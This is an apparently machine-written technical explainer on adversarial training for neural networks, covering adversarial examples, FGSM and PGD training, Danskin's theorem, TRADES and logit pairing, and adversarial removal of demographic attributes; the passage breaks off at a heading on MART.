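# Adversarial training: making neural networks robust and removing unwanted attributes

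## What is adversarial training, and what are its two uses?

Adversarial training is a family of methods for training a neural network to do a task while an opponent works against it. Researchers use the term for two rather different things.

In the first use, the opponent slightly alters the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, to cause mistakes, and the network learns to resist them. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in this sense, as including such altered inputs in training. In the second use, the opponent tries to use the numbers that the network computes internally to predict something the network should not rely on, such as a person's gender or the hospital a patient's record came from. The network learns to keep that information out of those numbers. *Fairness in Deep Learning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls this procedure adversarial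 training too.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "panda" or "gibbon". A neural network does this through many layers of simple arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written together as θ. The last layer gives each label a probability, and the network returns the most probable label.

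Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong the network is on an input x with correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, a list of how quickly the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved slightly. Ordinary training holds the example fixed, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a large set of examples. The gradient can also be calculated with respect to the input while the parameters are held fixed. It then shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel, so anyone who wants the network to fail can nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.

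### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed on purpose so that a network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that changes too small for a person to notice could change a network's answer.

The researchers started with an image x and a wrong label of their choice. They then searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value in the valid range. With AlexNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, they turned correctly classified photographs into images that AlexNet labelled "ostrich", although each looked the same as its original.

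Random noise does much less damage than a deliberate change. In one demonstration with handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none of the adversarial versions right, though their changes were roughly sixteen times smaller.

The best-known picture in the field comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and computed the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels for the image classifier GoogLeNet. They kept only the sign of each gradient entry and moved the corresponding pixel value by 0.007 in that direction. On GoogLeNet's numerical scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. This one-step method is called the fast gradient sign method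 (FGSM).

GoogLeNet labelled the original image "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019). That left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96.

Part of Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for why such small changes have such a large effect is that they add up across many inputs. In a model that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can move each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 numbers. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01, each number adds only 0.00007 on average, but together they add about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and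 colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to share its weakness.

The basic idea has barely changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted change to a real one in order to cause a wrong output.

### What the attacker may change

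"Slightly" needs an exact meaning before anyone can train a network against an attacker or test the result. Researchers write the change as δ and the altered input as x + δ, and they fix in advance a perturbation set, which contains all the changes the attacker may make. Usually this is every δ whose size is at most some limit ε. The size depends on the choice of norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into a single number, and two norms dominate the literature:

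- The ℓ∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares and take the square root.

*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tabulates published experiments under the ℓ∞ norm, and the most common limit is ε = 8/255. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit image records the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide these by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore allows the attacker to move each colour value up or down by at most eight steps. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be a valid image. The attacker may change every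 pixel at once, and in a different direction for each.

An ℓ2 limit instead caps the combined size of the changes to all the values in an image. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, is 32 pixels on a side and has 3,072 colour values. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could move a single colour value across half its range, or change every value by a little over two steps. A figure for ε therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale.

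Researchers use both norms to approximate what they care about, whether two images look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixel values a lot, so the rotated copy may fall outside a small ℓ∞ set even though anyone would still recognise the object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used ℓ∞ limits in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), but called fuller notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

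### The robustness game

With a perturbation set in hand, the first use of adversarial training has an exact goal. The trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when an attacker picks the most damaging allowed change for every single input. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, where S is the perturbation set, the problem is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

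The inner maximum, over δ, is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to an input, given its correct label, that raises the loss the most. E is the average of this worst-case loss over all the examples the network might receive. The outer minimum, over θ, is the trainer's problem of finding the parameters that make this average as low as possible. This is called a min-max problem because one side minimises a loss that an opponent maximises.

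The min-max problem has a different goal from ordinary training. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 5.0 on the worst allowed alterations, while network B has 0.4 and 0.9. A is better by the standard of ordinary training, which minimizes only the loss on unaltered images, but B is better for the min-max problem, which minimizes only the loss on the worst alterations.

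The attacker in the formula chooses a change after the network's parameters are set, and knows everything about the network, including those parameters. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no change in the perturbation set can fool the network on that input, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. For a large network, the exact maximum is usually impractical to compute, so trainers use an attack, a procedure that searches the perturbation set for a change that raises the loss. Two examples are FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps. The search can miss harmful changes, so a failed attack does not prove that none exist.

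For that reason, researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specific attack, which researchers name when they report the number.

### Representations and attributes

The second use of adversarial training involves the network's internal representation of its input. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) describe a common set-up that splits the classifier into two parts. The encoder turns the input x into a list of numbers, h(x), called the representation. The task head computes the answer from the representation alone. In their experiments, the inputs were Twitter messages, and one task was to predict whether a message was positive or negative in tone.

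Each message also came with an attribute, a fact about the example that the prediction should not depend on. Here the attribute was the author's race, gender or age. Leaving the attribute out of the input is not enough, because other features can reveal it. Du and colleagues mention that postcodes and surnames can be clues to race, and that a network can identify a patient's sex from an image of the retina, where even eye specialists see no sign of it.

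Researchers remove attributes for different reasons. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) wanted decisions that do not depend on gender or race, and they wanted to strip private information from images before anyone shared them. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) wanted a network trained on data from one source, such as computer-generated images, to work on data from another, such as real photographs. The attribute they removed was the source of the data, in the hope that features which do not reveal the source would work equally well on both.

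All of these projects rely on the representation being the task head's only input. If the representation contains no information about the attribute, the task head's answer cannot depend on the attribute.

### The attribute game

To push the attribute out, the trainer adds a third part, the attribute adversary. This is a network that receives the representation and tries to predict the attribute from it. It trains alongside the encoder, and the two have opposite aims. In the version that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, set out:

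- The encoder and the task head minimise: task loss − λ × adversary's loss.
- The attribute adversary minimises: adversary's loss.

The minus sign makes the encoder's loss rise when the adversary's loss falls, so this is again a min-max problem. Training therefore pushes the encoder toward representations in which the attribute is hard to find. In practice, the trainer can alternate between updating the two sides, or update both in a single pass with a technique called gradient reversal.

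The number λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the attribute relative to doing the task. Suppose the attribute has two equally common values, so an adversary that can only guess has a cross-entropy loss of about 0.69. One encoder gives a task loss of 0.30 and an adversary's loss of 0.20. A second gives 0.35 and 0.69, so it hides the attribute but does slightly worse on the task. The combined score is the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, and lower is better. With λ = 1 the scores are 0.10 and −0.34, which favors the second encoder. With λ = 0.05 they are 0.29 and about 0.32, which favors the first.

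Another reason the formula needs the task loss is that, as Edwards and Storkey point out, an encoder that only had to defeat the adversary could give the same representation for every input. Such a representation would hide the attribute perfectly but be useless for anything else.

After training, the standard way to check whether the attribute is gone is to use a probe, a new classifier that learns to predict the attribute from the representation while the encoder stays frozen. Elazar and Goldberg, who call it an attacker network, say that an attribute has leaked if such a classifier can predict it with better than chance accuracy. Leakage is the margin by which the probe's accuracy exceeds that of guessing. The right baseline for guessing depends on the data. If 80% of the people in a dataset are men, always guessing "man" is right 80% of the time, so a probe shows leakage only if its accuracy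 is above 80%.

### How the two games compare

| | Robustness game | Attribute game |
|---|---|---|
| Who the opponent is | An attack, which searches for a harmful change to each input | The attribute adversary, a second network with parameters of its own |
| What it may do | Add any change in the perturbation set to the input | Read the representation, without altering anything |
| How it is scored | By the classifier's loss on the altered input (higher is better for the attack) | By its own loss in predicting the attribute (lower is better for the adversary) |
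| What winning means for the network | The right label under every allowed change | Good task predictions from a representation on which no probe beats guessing |

The two uses differ mainly in where the opponent acts. The attacker changes the network's inputs and needs no information about attributes such as gender or hospital, while the attribute adversary reads the network's internal representations and leaves the inputs unchanged. The perturbation set explicitly limits the attacker, through ε. The attribute adversary has no similar limit, and its strength depends on its size and how well it is trained.

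Both games also differ from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). In these, one network produces artificial data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. The aim is to make the first network's output convincing.

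## How does training on worst-case perturbations work?

Solving the min-max problem exactly requires finding the most damaging allowed change to every training input. A short formula gives this change for a linear classifier, but for a large network the trainer has to search for it, and whether the training works depends largely on how good the search is.

### An exact answer for linear classifiers

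A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. With two possible labels, +1 and −1, it predicts +1 when the score is positive. The usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y × score)), where y is the correct label. This is the cross-entropy loss for two labels.

A model with weights w = (2, −1) receives the input x = (0.5, 0.2), whose correct label is +1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the loss is 0.371. An attacker can move each input number by up to ε = 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces the first number, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The input becomes (0.4, 0.3), the score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. No other allowed change raises the loss more, because each number adds to the score separately and has already moved as far as it can in the direction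 that lowers the score.

The score fell by 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1). The same rule holds for any linear classifier. Writing ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights, the worst-case loss on an example is:

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y × w·x))

The attacker no longer appears in this expression, so the trainer only has to minimise its average. Goodfellow and colleagues, who derived it, compared it with weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Here the penalty is subtracted from the score instead, so its effect shrinks as the classifier gets an example right by a wider margin.

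As in the earlier example of a 224-pixel image, this sum can be large even when every weight is small. The vector (2, −1) has a straight-line length of about 2.24. If that length is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each weight is only 0.08, but their absolute values add up to 62.6. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can then lower the score by 6.26 instead of 0.3. A linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST got 1.6% of the unaltered images wrong. It got 99% wrong when the images were perturbed with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

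### Deriving FGSM

A neural network's loss is not linear in its input, but over a short enough distance it is close to a straight line. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The attacker cannot affect the first term, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible. This is the linear problem again, with g in place of the weights. The best choice is δ = ε × sign(g), which moves every input number by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is called the fast gradient sign method.

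FGSM needs only one gradient, so it is fast enough to run throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of two losses, one on the original images and one on FGSM copies recomputed as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% on FGSM images, depending on the kind of noise. The adversarially trained network was still badly overconfident, averaging 81.4% confidence on the FGSM images it got wrong.

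### Why training on FGSM alone failed

Training on FGSM lowers the loss at the one point that FGSM picks. The network can achieve this by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface so that FGSM picks a harmless point.

Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by anything from −0.1 to +0.1, and the loss with no change is 0.2. For positive changes, the loss rises slightly, then falls to 0.1 at +0.1. For negative changes, it dips, then climbs to 3 at −0.1. The gradient at zero is positive, so FGSM changes the pixel by +0.1. The training loss is then only 0.1 even though a change of −0.1 still fools the network, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

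Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that it happens in practice. They tested a copy of Inception v3, an image classifier, that Kurakin and other collaborators had earlier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to resist a one-step attack. The attack was a variant of FGSM, with ε = 16/256, that steps towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It made the trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same ε, the trained network's error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step raised it to only 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the original image helped the attack less than a random step did.

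Mądry and colleagues found an even larger gap on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. A wide network trained on FGSM images classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. It scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones (90.3%), which suggests it had learned to recognise the narrow range of changes that FGSM makes. For smaller values of ε, where the loss stays closer to a straight line, they found FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

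The underlying problem is that the parameters being trained also determine how strong the attack is, so training can weaken the attack. Tramèr and colleagues responded with ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks that were trained beforehand and then frozen. The network in training cannot weaken an attack computed on a frozen network. Such attacks are still useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed to fool one network also fools another. In each batch, they replaced half of the images with attacked versions, alternating between the current network and the frozen ones as the source of the attack.

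| How Inception v3 was trained | Error on unaltered images | Error under a one-step attack on the network itself | Error under the worst attack transferred from other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |

The transferred attacks in the last column came from networks not used in the training. A larger network trained the same way ranked first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition, in which attackers had no access to the networks they attacked.

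With such access, the defence failed. Multi-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, caused about as many errors as before. Training on the random-start attack did not fix this. An MNIST network trained this way correctly classified over 90% of images perturbed by that attack, but only 18.0% of those perturbed by PGD with 20 steps. Researchers later found ways to make one-step training work.

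### The PGD training loop

Mądry and colleagues made the search itself stronger. Their attack, PGD, repeats the following update:

x_(t+1) = Π[ x_t + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) ]

Here x_t is the altered input after t steps, ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input, and α is the step size. Π is projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ limit, projection clips each value to its allowed range. For example, if a colour value started at 120 and may change by at most 8, a step of 2 from 127 would give 129, which projection reduces to 128.

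PGD computes a new gradient after every step, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. It also starts from a random point in the perturbation set, which helps it avoid misleading gradients near the original input. In the one-pixel example, if PGD started where the loss rises to the left, it would reach −0.1, where the loss is 3.

The full training procedure is:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
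2. Move each input to a random point in its perturbation set.
3. Holding the parameters fixed, apply the PGD update a set number of times to each input.
4. Holding the altered inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the parameters, using the original correct labels.
5. Move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss, then go on to the next batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the search can get from the original input to the edge of the set with steps to spare. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, they trained only on attacked inputs. They also saw no need for several random starts per batch, since each image gets a new start the next time it comes up.

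Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for every parameter update, which makes training several times as expensive.

### Why the trainer can hold the attack fixed

In step 4, the trainer computes the gradient as if the worst-case perturbation were fixed, although it may shift when the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, justifies this shortcut.

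Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, which is the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. If a single change δ* attains that maximum, then under the theorem's conditions:

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the attacked input, because δ* already maximizes the loss. After a very small change in the parameters, readjusting δ would barely increase the loss.

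This holds in the linear example. At the attacked input (0.4, 0.3), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.151, −0.113), and differentiating the exact worst-case formula gives the same answer. A step of size 1 against that gradient changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.151, −0.887) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.474 to 0.439.

The theorem requires the perturbation set to be closed and bounded, as the usual ε-limited sets are. It also requires the loss to have a continuous gradient with respect to the parameters everywhere. Many networks don't meet this condition because they use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so create kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

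A more serious problem is that the theorem needs an exact maximum, and PGD may stop far from one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one parameter θ and an attacker who picks any x between −1 and 1. The loss is max(θx, 0)². At θ = 1, the worst choice is x = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. But a gradient search that starts at x = 0 or any negative x never moves, because the gradient with respect to x is zero there. The gradient with respect to θ is also zero at these points, so training stops with the worst-case loss still at 1.

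Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is still the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so a training step should reduce the loss against an attacker confined to that region. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) contains a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximums, but it also assumes a loss without kinks.

### What happens when several attacks tie

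A step against the gradient at an exact maximum does not always reduce the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that it does at any exact maximum where the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

Cevher's lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a very simple example in which training on a worst-case perturbation increases the worst-case loss. The loss is θ × δ, where θ is the model's parameter and δ is a perturbation between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0, every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so gradient descent lowers θ below zero and the worst-case loss rises, however small the step.

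In that example θ = 0 was already the best possible value, but a tie can also lead to a bad step when the parameters could still be improved. Suppose two changes to an input, A and B, tie for worst. The gradient of the loss with respect to two parameters is (1, 2) under A and (1, −2) under B. If PGD finds A, the trainer moves the parameters along (−1, −2). A step of 0.01 times that vector lowers the loss under A by 0.05 and raises it under B by 0.03, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.03. Moving along (−1, 0) instead would have lowered the loss under both A and B.

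The original proof fails in this case. Its argument is that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, so moving the opposite way must lower it. That doesn't follow where the worst-case loss has a kink, and ties between attacks produce kinks.

Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different random starts end at clearly different changes with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected update, Danskin's Descent Direction, which increased robustness on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD training did in the early stages. PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way to rescale the numbers inside a network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Ties do limited harm, perhaps because PGD starts from a new random point each time, so a later pass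 can find B and correct for it.

Large parameter updates can stop adversarial training from converging, even with a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen when the attacker and the classifier take turns making their best possible response to each other.

A cycle could arise if, for example, an input feature equals +0.05 for one label and −0.05 for the other, and the attacker has ε = 0.1. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker reverses the feature's sign. A negative weight is then best for the altered inputs, but once the classifier switches to it, the attacker pushes the feature the other way and a positive weight is best again. Small steps on the exact worst-case loss avoid the cycle because they shrink the weight towards zero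 from either side.

### What Mądry and colleagues found in 2017

With so little theory available, the case for PGD training rested on experiments. Mądry and colleagues first tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima. For each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The endpoints were about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the perturbation set, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

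They also found that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side of a boundary, while a robust one has to put the whole perturbation set around the image on that side, which may require a more complicated boundary. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn the digits under ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy against 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

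The final MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and, at ε = 0.3, a robust accuracy of 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the best network had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 3.5% for an ordinarily trained one. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have done considerably better.

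MNIST is an unusually easy case because nearly every pixel is close to pure black or pure white. The first layer of the robust MNIST network had learned to use only three of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixel values below some threshold. Tramèr and colleagues reported that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. However, when Mądry and colleagues built the network's learned features in by hand, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

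### The part of the guarantee that is a conjecture

Mądry and colleagues hoped this approach would lead to networks with guaranteed robustness. A low enough worst-case loss rules out a successful attack by definition, but PGD may not find the worst case.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. The 100,000 restarts support the conjecture, and so does a test on CIFAR-10 in which a different gradient-based attack did no better than PGD, leaving 46.8% of images correctly classified compared with PGD's 45.8%. Neither result proves it, and they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

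Later work has not settled the matter. Liang and colleagues ran a self-tuning version of PGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and found that the usual step limit often stopped the search before it reached its highest loss. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that gradient attacks on inputs converge, but the proof applies only to very large networks with random initial parameters.

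Even if the conjecture holds, it covers only attackers who use gradients and stay inside the chosen perturbation set. Misleading gradients can also make PGD fail, as they did with FGSM, so a network can look more robust than it is. A guarantee requires either the exact inner maximum or a proven upper bound on it. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists exact combinatorial optimisation as a way to find the maximum and convex relaxation as a way to bound it. Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose answer is never too low.

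## How do the main variants change the training objective?

PGD training specifies which loss the attack raises, how far the attack may change the input, and which loss the trainer lowers. Most later methods still alternate between attacking and training, but change one or two of these choices.

Two surveys sort the methods differently. Bai and colleagues group them by idea: adding a penalty to the loss, strengthening the attack as training goes on, attacking with several networks, giving each input its own ε, using unlabelled data, and saving computation. Zhao and colleagues group them by what they change, which may be the data, the design of the network, or the training configuration (the loss, the labels and how the weights are adjusted). For example, Bai and colleagues classify a method that varies the strength of the attack as a curriculum, while Zhao and colleagues classify it as data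 enhancement.

Whatever the training objective, robustness can depend on the network's activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply this curve bends. Under all three training objectives they tried, robustness peaked when the curve's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

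### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

PGD training lowers the loss on attacked inputs only, which gives the trainer no direct way to decide how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that does. It starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

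Robust error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong either unaltered or after some allowed change. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network gets right unaltered but wrong after some allowed change. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches between labels.

A PGD-trained network in their comparison had a clean accuracy of 87.30% and a robust accuracy of 47.04% under 20-step PGD. Its natural error was therefore 12.70% and its boundary error at least 40.26%, so most of its errors under attack were on images it classified correctly without the attack.

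Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each kind of error with a loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β × max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. For each label, it multiplies the clean probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the clean probability to the attacked one, then adds up the results. It is zero when the two lists are identical. The weight β, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy on unaltered inputs.

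Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.6 on the attacked input. The cross-entropy loss on the clean input is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 = 1.46. Plain PGD training would give the same attacked input a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

The two totals are on different scales, so the larger one does not mean stricter training. The network can also lower them in different ways. If its clean prediction fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and nothing else changed, the TRADES loss would drop from 1.46 to 0.51, because the clean and adversarial predictions would match. The PGD training loss would stay at 0.51. A large β can therefore reward a network for being less confident on clean inputs.

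TRADES also changes the attack, which now searches for the input whose prediction diverges most from the prediction on the clean input. TRADES first adds a little random noise to the clean input, because the divergence there is at its minimum, zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack could not start. The attack doesn't use the correct label, so unlabelled images can contribute to the divergence term, and later work on extra data relies on this.

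For problems with two labels, Zhang, Xing and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on the gap between a network's robust error and the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all data distributions. The working algorithm departs from the theorem by leaving out a transformation of the accuracy term, extending the loss to many labels by analogy, and using PGD in place of the exact maximum. The theorem therefore motivates the loss but does not certify networks trained with it.

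With β near zero, TRADES is close to ordinary training. With a very large β, it favours a network that gives every input the same answer, since such a network has no boundary error. Between these extremes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ε of about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
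| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by about 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, where the task is easier, the same sweep barely affected clean accuracy.

The main comparison between TRADES and PGD training used WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. With β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for PGD training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%. With β = 1, TRADES did better than PGD training on both measures, with 49.14% robust accuracy and 88.64% clean accuracy.

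Much of that lead depends on when training stops. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, trained the same kind of network with both methods and measured its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at its peak and at the end of training. PGD training peaked at 52.68% and ended at 49.31%, while TRADES peaked at 56.40% and ended at 53.16%. Keeping the best version of the PGD-trained network thus gained 3.4 points, nearly as much as the 3.9 points gained by switching to TRADES and comparing the final networks.

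TRADES also had a smaller lead over PGD training under the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. This attack replaces cross-entropy with the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the wrong labels. At their best points, TRADES scored 51.98% and PGD training 50.73%.

### Why adversarial logit pairing failed

A year before TRADES, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a similar penalty, which grows with the distance between the logits of an image and those of its attacked copy. Logits are the raw scores that a network computes for the labels before turning them into probabilities.

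Kannan and colleagues reported that on ImageNet with ε = 16/255, adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, while PGD training kept 1.5%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) cut the released network's accuracy to 0.6% using ordinary PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps where the original evaluation had used 20. Their attack produced the target label 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that the published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

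Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two ways the method departed from the min-max problem. It minimised the classification loss on unaltered images instead of attacked ones, and its training attack steered each image towards a chosen wrong label instead of searching for the change that raised the loss most. The trained network had a bumpier loss surface, on which PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. This resembled the gradient masking that undermined FGSM training.

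TRADES minimises its classification loss on unaltered images too, so this choice cannot be the whole explanation. But its attack maximises the same divergence that training minimises, whereas in logit pairing the attack and training use different quantities. A small logit-pairing penalty under that attack is therefore little evidence that the penalty would stay small under the worst allowed change.

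Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested the wider family of logit pairing methods. Clean logit pairing is a low-compute version that pairs unaltered images and needs no attack during training. On MNIST, it seemed to give 62.4% robust accuracy under PGD with the usual settings, but this fell to 4.1% with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts.

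Adversarial pairing did slightly better when combined with adversarial training. In tests on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding the pairing penalty to training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5%. Adding it to training on attacked images alone lowered robust accuracy from 6.7% to 6.4%. The attacks used ε = 16/255, 400 PGD steps and 100 random starts.

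### MART: more weight on misclassified inputs

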